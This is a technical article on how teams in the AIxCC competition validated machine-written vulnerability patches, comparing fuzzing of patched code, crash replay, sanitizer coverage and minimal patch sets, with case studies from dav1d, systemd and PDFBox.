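They do not give the order in which the system ran these four checks. Running replay early would make sense, since it takes seconds and can rule out a bad patch before the longer checks.

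Neither Zhang and colleagues nor the PatcherY documentation specifies the fuzzer's starting inputs, its sanitizer or what the system did with a crash. All three affect how useful the five-minute run was. The 20 exploit inputs would make a good starting corpus because the fuzzer could begin near the old bug, whereas it might spend the whole run getting there from ordinary files.

How a system treats crashes matters just as much. For example, in the challenge built on the proxy program shadowsocks, the organisers planted five heap overflows in one large function that parses JSON. The crashes differ only in their line numbers, and the program has a single harness. A patch that correctly removed one overflow would still leave four for the fuzzer to find.

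If ARTIPHISHELL had rejected a patch after any crash, it would have discarded one that the organisers were willing to reward. Ignoring crashes in functions with a known second bug would have let a bad patch through. Comparing function names would not have helped either, because all five bugs are in the same function. Some systems avoided the problem by recognising the repeated pattern and fixing all five overflows in one patch.

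Under the steady-rate model from earlier, a run of T minutes exposes half of the flawed patches that crash at rate r when exp(−rT) = 1/2, or one crash every T/0.69 minutes. That is one crash every 7.2 minutes for a five-minute run and one every 36 seconds for a 25-second run, so the shorter run catches few flawed patches other than those that crash almost immediately.

In a 12-hour challenge, for example, a five-minute delay would lower the value of a patch by only 0.02 points. ARTIPHISHELL already waited at least an hour before submitting, so that it could choose a small set of patches that together stopped all the known exploit inputs. In the same challenge, a one-hour delay would lower the value of a patch by 0.25 points.

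Machine time was the larger burden. Projects took between 16 seconds and about eight minutes to build, and Shellphish cached earlier build results to speed up repeat builds. The network analyser Wireshark has 47 harnesses, so fuzzing one candidate patch for five minutes on each would take almost four hours of machine time, even with a single sanitizer.

### FuzzingBrain's patches without an exploit input

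Sources seem to disagree about whether FuzzingBrain fuzzed its patches. Zhang and colleagues say that both it and ARTIPHISHELL did. Sheng and colleagues, who built FuzzingBrain, require a valid patch to apply, compile, stop the known exploit inputs and pass the functional tests, but they don't mention fuzzing among these criteria. In their slides for the security conference DEF CON, they describe current validation as "just pov & functionality tests" and call for something more robust.

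Both accounts are right, because they concern different patches. When FuzzingBrain had an exploit input, it tested the patch by replaying that input and running functional tests. For vulnerabilities it suspected but could not trigger, it used a separate strategy called XPatch, which ran libFuzzer on the patched program. The team's paper and slides describe this step, and Zhang and colleagues' detailed comparison limits the fuzzing to patches without an exploit input.

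The sources still disagree about the fuzzing time. The paper, the slides and a September 2025 blog post by Sheng and colleagues give 60 seconds, but Zhang and colleagues give 25 in their study. The shorter figure is probably right for the final, because Zhang and colleagues worked from the submitted code and relied on it wherever it conflicted with what teams had told them. Three FuzzingBrain developers (Huang, Sheng and Xu) also co-wrote the study and helped check its classification of techniques.

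XPatch started only after half of the available time had passed without an exploit input. If the challenge was a change to existing code, XPatch gave a model every function the change touched. If the bug could be anywhere in the project, a model gave each function the harness could reach a score from 1 to 10 for likely flaws. XPatch kept those that scored at least 7, normally no more than five functions, and asked for patches to them. It then fuzzed the patched program and rejected the patch if a new crash appeared.

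ARTIPHISHELL re-fuzzed patched code in addition to replaying the original exploit input. FuzzingBrain had no such input here, so it fuzzed instead of replaying, without a crashing input as a starting point.

It was a weak substitute because XPatch ran only after libFuzzer and the language models had spent half the challenge failing to crash the unpatched program. If hours of searching had not triggered the bug in the unpatched code, another 25 seconds on the patched code were very unlikely to do so, and even an empty patch would almost always have passed.

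The run could still catch a patch that broke something new, such as one that crashed the program on ordinary input. Like Opad, XPatch's test detects new damage but overlooks bugs that were there before. It could also detect fewer kinds of bugs because Sheng and colleagues, to save money, had turned off UndefinedBehaviorSanitizer for every project and MemorySanitizer for projects with more than ten harnesses.

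Teams had a reason to submit such patches because the final's scoring rules no longer tied a patch to the team's own exploit input. A lucky guess could earn 4.5 points at the halfway mark, falling to 3 at the deadline. FuzzingBrain limited the damage from bad guesses by submitting at most three XPatches per challenge. For vulnerabilities with a known exploit input, the limit was five patches.

FuzzingBrain's ordinary checks also failed during the final. Sheng and colleagues later found that a function call was missing a parameter, which made the patching processes crash silently, so the system submitted many patches without replaying even the known exploit inputs.

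### Accuracy and points

The table gives Zhang and colleagues' figures for patches, with the number of correct patches calculated from the percentages. The counts exclude duplicates.

| Team | Patches submitted | Correct | Accuracy | Patch points | Fuzzed patched code | Patched without an exploit input |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shellphish | 11 | 11 | 100% | 54.3 | five minutes | no |
| Team Atlanta | 37 | 31 | 83.8% | 171.0 | no | no |
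| Trail of Bits | 24 | 19 | 79.2% | 100.9 | no | no |
| 42-b3yond-6ug | 4 | 3 | 75.0% | 14.2 | no | no |
| Lacrosse | 3 | 1 | 33.3% | 4.9 | no | yes |
| Theori | 63 | 20 | 31.7% | 101.6 | no | yes |
| All You Need Is A Fuzzing Brain | 60 | 14 | 23.3% | 68.8 | 25 seconds, some patches | yes |

The two teams that fuzzed patched code came first and last in accuracy. Shellphish's perfect record is only weak evidence for re-fuzzing because it rests on 11 patches. If each patch had independently had an 83.8% chance of being right, matching Team Atlanta's accuracy, Shellphish would still have got all 11 right about one time in seven. Its record is compatible with a true accuracy as low as 76% at the 95% confidence level.

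The 11 patches had also passed several other checks. ARTIPHISHELL replayed up to 20 exploit inputs and asked a language model to judge each patch, and either step could have removed wrong patches before fuzzing. Zhang and colleagues think the perfect score probably reflects strict filtering, including the fuzzing, and the particular challenges that Shellphish patched. They do not think it shows that the system had solved the problem of wrong patches, many of which never cause a crash.

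Shellphish and Trail of Bits each had 28 accepted exploit inputs, but Trail of Bits scored higher on patches. It submitted 24 patches, of which five were wrong, and earned 100.9 points for the other 19. Shellphish submitted 11 patches, all correct, and earned 54.3 points. Its better accuracy did not make up for having eight fewer correct patches. A single patch can cover several vulnerabilities, so the patch counts don't show exactly how many vulnerabilities each team fixed.

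ARTIPHISHELL may have written few patches to begin with, so that shortfall shouldn't be blamed on the fuzzing step either. Shellphish reported several faults in its system, including a wrongly configured budget for language models. It spent $2,900 of its $50,000 allowance on them, while Team Atlanta spent $29,400.

Speed explains little of the gap between Shellphish and Team Atlanta. Atlanta averaged 5.5 points per correct patch and Shellphish 4.9, which correspond to submitting patches after about 16% and 35% of the available time, respectively. If Shellphish had been as fast as Atlanta, its 11 patches would have earned about 6 more points. The other 110 points come from Atlanta's 20 additional correct patches.

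Low accuracy is much more closely associated with writing patches without an exploit input than with re-fuzzing. The three teams whose systems could write such patches were the three least accurate. Trail of Bits' *AIxCC finals* (2025) describes Trail of Bits, Shellphish and Team Atlanta as the conservative teams on patching, and they were the three most accurate. A team that patches only bugs it can reproduce with a crash has an input to replay and a stack trace to guide the model, and it avoids patching bugs that do not exist.

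Even this pattern may be due in large part to chance. Lacrosse submitted only three patches. Zhang and colleagues attribute the low figures for Theori and All You Need Is A Fuzzing Brain mainly to bursts of invalid submissions on one or two challenges, probably because many processes wrote patches in parallel without enough checks for duplicates. FuzzingBrain could run 20 to 30 patching processes at once for a single vulnerability. Its missing parameter then let untested patches through, and fuzzing could not have helped if the system skipped its checks.

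Because of the bursts, the accuracy multiplier cut Theori's total by 16.3 points. The team finished third, 8.7 points behind Trail of Bits, and would have come second without the penalty.

In practice, the teams also faced different tests. Trail of Bits and Theori scored little after the third and fourth of the seven phases, probably because a huge Wireshark build filled their disks. FuzzingBrain submitted nothing after the fourth day. Atlanta's system silently failed on every challenge built on the Java library POI, and 42-b3yond-6ug lost most of its patch points to a submission bug. Each accuracy figure therefore describes a different selection of bugs, some much easier to fix than others.

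Measuring what five minutes of fuzzing added would require all of ARTIPHISHELL's candidate patches, including the discarded ones, and a judgement of whether each was correct. Someone could then count the wrong patches that only the fuzzer caught and the correct patches that it rejected. The competition's records do not allow this, because the organisers collected them mainly for live monitoring and scoring. Zhang and colleagues did not run an ablation, which would have tested the systems with one component removed at a time, because moving seven large systems onto a common platform would have taken too many resources. A follow-up project called OSS-CRS is now building such a platform.

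## Atlantis and Buttercup: replaying patches against a growing set of crashes

Team Atlanta's Atlantis and Trail of Bits' Buttercup, which came first and second in the AIxCC final, fuzzed only the unpatched program. Their fuzzers kept running throughout a challenge, and each new crash became another test for the patches already written. This is variant replay with a growing set of inputs, so a patch that looks sound after one hour can still fail in the fifth.

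### From crash to patch in Atlantis

*ATLANTIS* (2025), Team Atlanta's technical report, describes the patching system that competed. *PATCHISLAND* (Kim, Min and colleagues, 2026) presents it as a standalone system, designed to sit between a continuous fuzzing service and a project's bug tracker. In both, a coordinator receives the crashes and assigns work to four workers, which run the language-model agents that write patches.

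Each crash arrives with the names of its project, harness and sanitizer. The coordinator first replays the crashing input on the program with each existing patch applied in turn. If a patch stops the crash, the coordinator treats the crash as a duplicate and drops it without calling a language model. Otherwise the crash joins a queue and several workers try to patch it in parallel. Each worker runs its agents one after another until one succeeds.

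Team Atlanta chose to use the first valid patch because patches lost value over time and because a system that waits for every worker can hang if one fails. But this rule favours fast agents over careful ones. During development, Kim and colleagues saw some agents quickly produce patches that removed a function or returned early, which pass the checks when a project has few functional tests. They therefore put the agents most likely to write correct patches first.

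The coordinator then checks the winning patch again. Agents use cached builds and other shortcuts to save time, but for this check the coordinator runs the organisers' unmodified scripts, according to Team Atlanta's *Ensembles of Agents for Robust and Effective Automated Patching*. The coordinator also rejects any patch that edits a harness or a file that isn't source code.

Every new patch leads to more replays, which Kim and colleagues divide into two phases:

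- **Crashes.** More crashes may have joined the queue while the agents were working. The coordinator replays each of them on the newly patched program and removes those that no longer crash. (The check on arrival also belongs to this phase.)
- **Patches.** The coordinator goes through the stored patches and replays the crashes belonging to each one on the newly patched program. If the new patch stops all of an older patch's crashes, the coordinator merges the two and reports the update to the developer.

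The second phase can correct an earlier mistake. The new patch exists because no older patch stopped the latest crash, so if it also stops every crash that an older patch stopped, it is the better of the two, judging by replay alone. The technical report describes a different check at this point. The coordinator looks for a patch, written in the meantime, that already stops the latest crash, and if it finds one, the new patch is redundant. This prevents duplicate submissions, but it keeps whichever patch came first.

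### When one patch stops two crashes

Both phases assume that two crashes have the same cause if one patch stops both. Kim and colleagues state this assumption for correct patches, but the coordinator can't determine which patches are correct.

A patch that is too narrow does limited harm. If the first patch to the record library rejects only n = 200, the next crashing length looks like a new bug, and the agents write another patch. It is worse for a patch to be too broad, because it can hide other bugs. Atlantis once stopped a crash in a JSON parser by catching the array-index exception at the top level and returning null, which left the fault in the parser. If a second fault in the parser had raised the same exception, this patch would have stopped that crash too, and the coordinator would have discarded the input as a duplicate.

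Even a good patch can merge bugs that someone else would count separately. The JSON code in shadowsocks checked for too few remaining bytes before comparing the input with the keywords "true", "false" and "null". Atlantis had a crashing input only for "true", but its patch corrected all three checks, which the organisers counted as three vulnerabilities. Kim and colleagues conclude that deciding whether two bugs are the same is highly subjective, and warn that merging could favour sprawling patches that address several issues at once.

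The method saved a lot of work. In the final, Atlantis used patches to identify 65 of its 122 submitted exploit inputs (53%) as duplicates. Another 17 inputs came from two vulnerabilities that the agents failed to patch, so the coordinator had no patch it could use to recognise them as duplicates.

### 84 of 92, and 31 of 43

For their internal evaluation, Kim and colleagues gave the system the organisers' exploit inputs for 92 planted vulnerabilities. It produced a plausible patch, meaning one that stopped the crash and passed the functional tests, for 84 of them (91%). The better of two rival patching systems did so for 57. The results table lists 57 for Buttercup and 16 for Theori's RoboDuck, but the accompanying text reverses the two figures.

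In the competition, Atlantis had to find the crashes itself. The organisers tested its patches on the pooled exploit inputs, reviewed them by hand, and credited it with finding 43 vulnerabilities and patching 31 of them (72%). The stricter judging only partly explains the lower rate. For example, Atlantis failed to patch three vulnerabilities in systemd because a broken symbolic link stopped the patching system from starting.

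Kim and colleagues later went through the 42 patches that Atlantis had submitted. (Zhang and colleagues' count of 37 leaves out duplicates.)

| Type of bug | Exploit inputs | Patches submitted | Correct patches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted by the organisers | 99 | 28 | 27 |
| Not planted | 23 | 14 | 4 |

All 42 patches had passed replay, yet 11 were wrong, and ten of those were for bugs that the organisers had not planted. Kim and colleagues attribute those ten wrong patches to a lack of functional tests for the unplanted bugs. Replaying more crashing inputs would not have exposed a patch like the one that catches the parser's exception, because that patch makes each of those inputs produce a null result instead of a crash.

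### How many inputs, and when

Buttercup repeatedly creates, tests and refines a patch, according to Trail of Bits' *Buttercup is now open source* (2025). Zhang and colleagues report that it tests each version on up to 15 exploit inputs per sanitizer and uses the same limit before submission. Its root-cause agent also receives up to 15 variants of the crash.

Atlantis's agents tested on one input while writing a patch, and the system tried all known inputs before submission. FuzzingBrain also started with one input, then used up to five. Zhang and colleagues describe this expansion as the usual approach, since a small set keeps the writing loop fast, but their detailed comparison shows it in only these two systems. Lacrosse used one input at both stages, and the other systems used the same larger set at both.

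When a model writes the patch, testing on several inputs from the start can expose mistakes while the model is still working. For example, if the patch to the record library rejects only lengths above 128, an input with n = 90 reveals the mistake. In Atlantis, the same mistake would appear only after the agent had finished.

Buttercup may never keep the input with n = 90, though. According to Trail of Bits' *Buckle Up, Buttercup* (2025), the system first filters out stack traces it has already seen, then groups crashes with similar traces, and then groups crashes that the same patch stops. It keeps merging groups as new crashes come in. In the record library, AddressSanitizer stops the program at the same byte for n = 90 and n = 200, so the two stack traces would normally be identical. If n = 90 came second, the filter would discard it as a repeat, although it is the input that exposes the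 bad patch.

Filtering crashes by stack trace helps a system avoid writing two patches for one bug, but it also removes the near-duplicates needed to test a patch. A system could hide the duplicates from its patch writers and keep them for replay.

### The smallest set of patches

A system that submits one patch per crash sends in many duplicates. Four finalists, including Atlantis and Buttercup, therefore looked for the smallest set of patches that together stop every known crash. If C is the set of crashes and P the set of candidate patches, the task is to find the smallest subset S of P such that

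for every crash c in C, at least one patch in S stops c

Suppose the record library has a second bug, which makes it follow a null pointer when a record has an unknown tag. The fuzzers find three crashing inputs: one with n = 200, one with n = 90, and a short record with an unknown tag. The system replays each input on each patched program.

| Patch | n = 200 | n = 90 | Unknown tag |
|---|---|---|---|
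| A: reject n above 128 | stops | crashes | crashes |
| B: reject n above 60 | stops | stops | crashes |
| C: reject unknown tags | crashes | crashes | stops |
| D: reject every record | stops | stops | stops |

D stops all three crashes, so D alone is the smallest set, but it makes the library useless. The calculation favours destructive patches unless functional tests remove them first, and one of the four finalists that used it, 42-b3yond-6ug, skipped the projects' tests. Without D, no single patch is enough. A and B together don't stop the unknown-tag crash, and A and C don't stop the n = 90 crash, so the smallest set is B and C. Trying every combination is practical for a small number of patches, since ten patches have only 1,023 non-empty combinations.

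The result also depends on when the system calculates it. Atlantis considers only the crashes that its earlier patches don't stop. If the inputs arrive in the order shown and the agents write A, B and C in turn, Atlantis submits all three patches, including the faulty A. Buttercup recalculates over all known crashes each time, so its preferred set changes from A to B and then to B and C. But it submits patches immediately, so it has already submitted A. ARTIPHISHELL waits longer before submitting, so it could have dropped A if the input with n = 90 had turned up in time. Recalculating can find a smaller set, but Zhang and colleagues note that it risks duplicate submissions, since the new set may cover crashes that an earlier patch already stops.

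Replaying each patch separately can also mislead. Suppose an input contains two records, the first with n = 90 and the second with an unknown tag. With only B applied, the program crashes on the second record, and with only C, it crashes on the first. Applying both patches would fix the program, but the table would show a crash that neither patch stops, and the system would request another patch.

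### Compared with fuzzing the patched program

Growing the crash set takes little extra work, because the fuzzers have to run anyway to find bugs. Testing a patch against the set takes one build for each sanitizer the crashes need and one short run per input. Builds take most of the time, and Kim and colleagues report that caching cut build time by 55% on average across the C projects where it worked. Re-fuzzing needs the same builds plus a separate fuzzing run for each candidate patch.

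Atlantis also tests all candidate patches on the same inputs, as in any variant replay. Every input that makes a patch fail also crashes the original program, so Atlantis can request another patch whether the old one was incomplete or the bug is new. With re-fuzzing, by contrast, someone must first work out whether a crash is related to the patch.

The main weakness is that fuzzing the old code can't reveal an error that exists only in the new code. Suppose a patch to the record library correctly rejects n above 60 but also adds a zero byte after the payload. When n is exactly 60, the tag and payload fill the 64-byte buffer, and the extra byte lands outside it. The unpatched library handles n = 60 correctly, so this input will never be added to the crash set. Fuzzing the patched code would probably find the error quickly, because that code compares n with 60 and comparison tracing gives the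 fuzzer that number.

Patches do introduce errors of this kind. When Zhang and colleagues tested two patching agents on the competition's vulnerabilities, one patch to systemd caused a memory leak by removing a call that freed memory. The patch passed the build, replay and functional tests, but human reviewers caught the leak.

The crash set can also be too small to test a patch well. Atlantis's 99 inputs for planted bugs covered 33 vulnerabilities, an average of three each. With so few, the patch that rejects only lengths above 128 could easily pass. More inputs help only if they test the patch in different ways. Lacrosse produced more than 1,200 exploit inputs for one vulnerability, but if all had used a length above 128, they would have tested that patch no better than a single input.

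Pooling crashes from several systems may give more variety, since different fuzzers tend to reach a bug in different ways. In *OSS-CRS*, Chin, Kim and colleagues describe a framework that lets several cyber reasoning systems run on the same project and exchange crashing inputs and patches as they work. Its built-in patch checks still rebuild the project, replay crashing inputs and run the project's regression tests, so they would miss a crash that exists only in the patched code unless one of those inputs or tests triggered it.

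## Bugs in dav1d, systemd and pdfbox: what a fuzzing run cannot see

Fuzzing the patched program can expose errors that crashes from the old code would not reveal, but only if the build reports the error, the harness reaches it and the run gets that far. In three projects from the AIxCC final, most teams' systems did not meet one of these conditions. Zhang and colleagues describe the cases as problems of finding and reproducing bugs, and they did not measure the effect on patch tests. Applying the cases to patched code is an inference from how the tools work, but a fairly safe one, because a test that can't make the unpatched program crash would also accept an empty patch.

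### dav1d: an overflow that needs the right build

For the final, the organisers used the video decoder dav1d as it stood just before the fix for a bug found in late 2023, according to AIxCC's *CVE-2024-1580*. Galloway (2024), the Google engineer who found the bug, explains it in a guest post for Project Zero, Google's vulnerability research team. When dav1d decodes with several threads, it calculates where the data for each tile of the picture starts. For a very large frame, the result overflows a signed 32-bit integer. The decoder derives pointers from the wrong value and later writes through them.

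UndefinedBehaviorSanitizer reports the addition itself. AddressSanitizer does not check arithmetic, so it could report an error only later, if the decoder wrote to an address marked as off limits. One of Galloway's two test files produces pointers within the program's normal address range, where a write might hit valid memory.

Several teams ran UndefinedBehaviorSanitizer, but only Trail of Bits handled this bug correctly. Its system earned 11.9 of the 12 points available for an exploit input, a patch and a bundle. Given how fast points decayed, it must have submitted the input and the patch within the first tenth of the time allowed. The bug was evidently not hard to find or fix for a system that properly handled the sanitizer's report.

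A careless patch could silence that report and keep the bug. In simplified form:

```c
/* before: the sanitizer reports an overflow */
int off = row_off + cols * 4;

/* after: same wrong offset, no report */
int off = (int)((unsigned)row_off + (unsigned)cols * 4u);
```

Unsigned arithmetic never counts as undefined behaviour, and converting the result back to a signed integer restores the wrong offset. The optional check for unsigned wraparound would not reliably help, because if the true sum lies between 2³¹ and 2³², the unsigned sum is correct and the error occurs in the explicit conversion. Only a later bad write could reveal the bug in this patch. If the address lies outside the valid range, as with Galloway's other test file, the program crashes in any build. Otherwise the tester needs AddressSanitizer, and even that may miss the write.

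The harness mattered as much as the sanitizer, because a patch that changed nothing would have passed under the harness's original limit on frame size. OSS-Fuzz had been fuzzing dav1d before Galloway found the bug, but its harness rejected frames larger than 4096 × 4096 pixels because OSS-Fuzz gives a fuzzer only 2.5 gigabytes of memory. On 64-bit systems, dav1d sets no limit by default, so a frame can measure 50,000 × 50,000 pixels, about 149 times as many as the harness allowed. Galloway removed the harness's limit, ran the multi-threaded harness with UndefinedBehaviorSanitizer, and triggered the overflow.

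### What AddressSanitizer does not report

AddressSanitizer checks whether the program may use an address at that moment, but it keeps no record of which object the programmer meant to use. Serebryany and colleagues designed it with redzones between blocks and a quarantine for freed memory, and this design causes it to miss several kinds of bugs.

An overflow can stay inside one block:

```c
struct record { char buf[64]; int trusted; };
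struct record *r = malloc(sizeof *r);   /* one block of 68 bytes */
memcpy(r->buf, input, 68);              /* overwrites trusted: no report */
```

The redzone starts after the whole structure, so AddressSanitizer allows access to all 68 bytes. UndefinedBehaviorSanitizer would report an access to `r->buf[64]`, because the array is declared with 64 elements, but this sanitizer does not check the length passed to `memcpy`. If a patch to the record library moved its buffer into a structure like this one, overflows of up to four bytes would stop producing reports. C++ containers raise a similar problem, because a vector often reserves more memory than its elements occupy. AddressSanitizer can detect accesses to the unused part only where the library's developers have added calls that mark it, and LLVM warns that this feature is prone to false positives.

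An access can also jump over the redzone:

```c
char *a = malloc(64), *b = malloc(64);
a[64] = 1;       /* lands in the redzone: report */
a[b - a] = 1;    /* lands in b: no report */
```

The record library copies one byte at a time, so any overflow reaches the redzone first. A patch that replaced the loop with a write at a calculated position would lose that protection. The dav1d bug is this more dangerous kind, because the wrong offset can move a pointer a long way at once.

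Quarantine delays the reuse of freed memory, but not forever:

```c
free(p);
/* many later frees push p's block out of quarantine */
char *q = malloc(64);   /* may receive p's old address */
p[0] = 1;               /* if so, changes q: no report */
```

This matters most for pointers that a program keeps for a long time, such as in a cache. A patch that frees an entry earlier but leaves the cached pointer in place could pass a test in which the program uses the pointer only after the allocator has reused the memory.

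Finally, the compiler can add checks only to code that it compiles with the sanitizer switched on:

```c
/* in a library built without AddressSanitizer */
void mask(char *p, int n) { for (int i = 0; i < n; i++) p[i] ^= 0x55; }

/* in the program under test */
char *buf = calloc(64, 1);
mask(buf, 65);          /* changes a redzone byte: no report */
```

The sanitizer supplies the memory allocator for the whole program, so the redzone exists, but nothing checks the library's access to it. AddressSanitizer could still catch the error if the library made that access through a common function such as `memcpy`, which the sanitizer replaces with its own version. Hand-written assembly has no compiler-added checks either, and dav1d contains optimised assembly for most of the processors it supports.

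### Why one build is not enough

AddressSanitizer does not detect reads of memory that the program never set. MemorySanitizer does, but Clang does not allow both in the same build, and a test in Google's copy of the compiler's test suite checks for this restriction. In the LLVM mailing-list thread *Using Multiple Sanitizers on one program*, the tools' developers attribute the restriction to design limitations and add that combining the two would add their slowdowns together and require much more memory. AddressSanitizer and UndefinedBehaviorSanitizer can be used in the same build.

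The table shows what the typical slowdowns mean for a five-minute run, assuming that the harness handles 10,000 inputs a second without a sanitizer.

| Build | Typical slowdown | Inputs in five minutes |
|---|---|---|
| No sanitizer | none | 3 million |
| UndefinedBehaviorSanitizer | small | somewhat under 3 million |
| AddressSanitizer | 2× | 1.5 million |
| MemorySanitizer | 3× | 1 million |
| MemorySanitizer, tracing where unset values came from | 4.5× to 6× | 500,000 to 670,000 |

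According to LLVM, MemorySanitizer also doubles a program's memory use, or triples it with tracing. Under a 2.5-gigabyte limit like OSS-Fuzz's, that leaves the program about half or a third of the memory. MemorySanitizer's false reports from uninstrumented code could count against a correct patch. To avoid them, developers may have to use ordinary C in place of inline assembly that writes to memory.

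Other tools find different errors. *The Illusion of Safety* (2026) compares sanitizers with ESBMC, a model checker, which analyses possible executions up to a set number of loop iterations. In a large collection of C++ programs written by people and by language models, ESBMC flagged 1,160 that the sanitizers did not, and the sanitizers flagged 537 that ESBMC did not. The reported overlap implies that both flagged only about 130. In one program, UndefinedBehaviorSanitizer detected a counter that overflows after 2³¹ loop iterations, far beyond ESBMC's limit. A model checker's flag is harder to act on than a crash, since there may be no realistic input that triggers the error. Still, the small overlap is a good reason not to treat a clean sanitizer run as a general safety check.

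### systemd: a crash on the second execution

In systemd, which manages services on most Linux systems, the organisers planted a double free in shared memory-management code. Functions that free memory there should also reset the freed variable to NULL, AIxCC's *Littoral Bonsai* explains, and the planted version did not. The crash came only on the second execution, probably because a variable kept its old value between runs. A small function with the same pattern would be:

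```c
static char *name;          /* keeps its value between runs */
void run(const char *input) {
    free(name);             /* second run: frees the old block again */
    name = strdup(input);
    free(name);             /* should also set name to NULL */
}
```

On the first call `name` is NULL, and freeing NULL does nothing. On the second call `name` still points to the block that the first call freed, so AddressSanitizer reports a double free.

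The organisers ran each input 100 times by default. Some teams' systems ran each input once and discarded valid exploit inputs that didn't cause a crash on that run. A system that replayed an input only once on a patched program could likewise get no crash and approve a patch that did nothing.

Re-fuzzing would do better at first, because libFuzzer runs many inputs in one process and the second execution comes almost immediately. But if the tester then tries to confirm the crash by running the saved input once in a new process, the program won't crash, and the tester may put the first crash down to chance and pass the faulty patch. A fuzzer that starts a new process for every input would never trigger the crash. The easiest precaution is to run the original exploit input on the unpatched program, with exactly the settings the tester will use on the patch, and to raise the number of repetitions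 until the program crashes.

The same bug shows how a patch can pass under one harness and fail under another. At least two systemd harnesses can trigger it, one for command-line arguments and one for time values. The organisers note that several edits would stop the single crash, but only one removes the cause. When Zhang and colleagues tested two patching agents on this bug, some patches changed the code that called the faulty memory function but not the function itself. Such a patch could pass any amount of fuzzing with the first harness, because the remaining faulty path starts in code that only the second harness runs.

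Systemd has 47 harnesses, so fuzzing all of them for every candidate patch takes a lot of computing time. A tester could use coverage data to pick the ones that reach the faulty function, whether or not the patch edits it. But the same bug can produce different errors in different harnesses. A second planted double free in systemd crashes three harnesses, but in a fourth it triggers an assertion, which is a consistency check in systemd's own code. Anyone who matched crashes by error type would mistake that assertion for a different bug.

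### pdfbox: one timeout in front of other bugs

PDFBox, a Java library for PDF files, had eight planted vulnerabilities in one challenge. Six of them could be reached through a single harness that extracts text. Four of these caused timeouts, and two made the program run out of memory. Once the fuzzer had triggered one of the timeouts, it kept hitting the same one, which prevented it from reaching the two memory bugs. The order of the list in AIxCC's *Lemon Aquarium* suggests that this timeout came from a PDF whose page tree loops back on itself. None of the teams' systems tried temporarily patching the loop so that fuzzing could continue.

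Suppose a patch correctly fixes one of the memory bugs but leaves the page-tree loop in place. A test that treats every timeout as a failure rejects the patch. If the test ignores timeouts, each one still takes the full time limit. With a limit of 25 seconds per input, 24 timeouts would fill a ten-minute run, and the fuzzer might never reach the patched code.

Timeouts are also hard to tell apart because their crash signatures are nearly identical, so the teams' deduplication merged different bugs into one. If a patch fails to stop the loop it was written for, a tester may mistake the remaining timeout for the known one in the page tree and accept the patch.

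One of the two hidden memory bugs is a failed fix. The organisers had built in a size limit to prevent huge allocations, but the calculation behind it overflows, so a very small file can make the parser allocate 2 gigabytes. The patch to the record library that tests n + 4 has the same flaw. Re-fuzzing is supposed to catch this kind of mistake, but the organisers thought this one would be very difficult to find by fuzzing with the harnesses they supplied. They had produced the exploit input fairly easily, using a custom harness and custom sample files that the teams did not receive.

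A temporary fix for the page-tree loop in the test build would let the fuzzer get past it, and the original exploit input would give the fuzzer a better starting point. Some bugs would remain out of reach because triggering them takes too long or requires too large an input. GitHub's *Bugs that survive the heat of continuous fuzzing* describes a reference counter in the PDF library Poppler that wraps around after about 4.3 billion increments. Demonstrating the bug took 12 hours, whereas fuzzers usually allow an input well under a second. An overflow in the XML library libxml2 needs an input of more than 2 gigabytes.

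### Code and formats out of the harness's reach

Fuzzing can miss large parts of a project for years if its harnesses don't reach them. The multimedia framework GStreamer had been in OSS-Fuzz for seven years when a GitHub researcher found 29 new vulnerabilities in it in December 2024. It had only two active harnesses, which covered about 19% of its code. Fuzzing with those harnesses would not run a patch to the other 81%, so it could not show whether the patch fixed the bug.

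Poppler looked much better, with 16 harnesses and about 60% coverage, but the OSS-Fuzz build left out DjVuLibre, a library that the document viewer Evince installs by default. The researcher found a critical vulnerability in DjVuLibre. GitHub attributes the missed bugs in the image library Exiv2 to a habit of fuzzing the code that reads files and neglecting the code that writes them. The researcher aims for more than 90% coverage before moving on to other techniques. For a patch test, overall coverage matters less than whether the fuzzer ran the changed lines and the functions that depend on them, which a coverage report can show.

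A fuzzer has to run the changed line to find a bug in it, but that may not be enough. GitHub gives the example of a web server that divides by 4,312 minus a padding length chosen by the client. The server crashes only when the padding is exactly 4,312. The fuzzer had run the function 1,910 times without a crash, so a coverage report would have marked the line as tested. The comparison tracing that helped with the record library does not help here, since the program never compares the padding with anything. Clang can also trace the values used in divisions, but the tester has to turn that on.

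Input formats can prevent a fuzzer from reaching code that the harness could reach in principle. Some AIxCC bugs lay behind zlib compression, URL encoding or Unicode normalisation. If the vulnerable parser reads compressed data, changing a random byte usually damages the compressed stream, and the program rejects the input before the parser runs. Even the original exploit input is therefore a poor starting point for mutation. A harness that compresses the data after mutation would solve this, but someone has to write it. In one curl challenge, the input had to pass through AES encryption and Base64 encoding, and neither the teams nor Zhang and colleagues' own fuzzing triggered the bug.

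In that experiment, Zhang and colleagues fuzzed each vulnerable harness three times, using 16 processor cores for up to six hours per run. They found 30 of the 40 C vulnerabilities but only 4 of the 23 in Java. They missed the other 29 in all three runs, each far larger than ARTIPHISHELL's five minutes of fuzzing. A patch test can start from the original exploit input, but if a patch blocks only that input, the same obstacles may keep the fuzzer from finding a similar input that still causes a crash.

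### Flaws that no memory check covers

Suppose a patch stops an overflow by writing the data to a temporary file that every user of the machine can read. The patch creates a new security hole, but none of the sanitizer builds would report it, because the program uses its memory correctly and performs no undefined operation. To catch the wrong permission, a tester has to write a check for it, such as an assertion in the harness that inspects the file after each run.

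PDFBox's developers released an incomplete fix for a flaw of this kind. An example program that extracts files attached to a PDF could write outside its permitted folder, so they added a path check. According to Apache, the check did not account for the separator at the end of the folder's name, so a program limited to `/home/ABC` could also write to `/home/ABCDEF`. Two releases included the mistake, and Apache PDFBox now lists it as a separate vulnerability.

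Jazzer's hook for file access could detect the bad write if a harness ran the example program and the tester configured the hook with the allowed folder. The fuzzer would also have to generate a folder name that begins with the allowed folder's name, which random changes to a PDF are unlikely to produce. If the hook compared only the opening characters of the two paths, it would repeat the developers' mistake and accept the patch.

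## AutoPatchBench: ten minutes of fuzzing, then expert review

Measuring how often wrong patches get through fuzzing requires fuzzing a batch of machine-written patches for a fixed time, then having experts review those that pass. Meta did this in April 2025 for AutoPatchBench, its benchmark for AI systems that repair C and C++ vulnerabilities found by fuzzing. Security experts reviewed 44 patches that had passed ten minutes of fuzzing and accepted five.

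### Choosing the bugs

The bugs come from ARVO, a dataset that Mei, Del Castillo and colleagues describe in *ARVO* (2026). When Meta used it, ARVO held more than 5,000 reproducible vulnerabilities that OSS-Fuzz had found in over 250 projects. Each entry has a crashing input, the developers' fix and a way to rebuild the project as it was before and after that fix.

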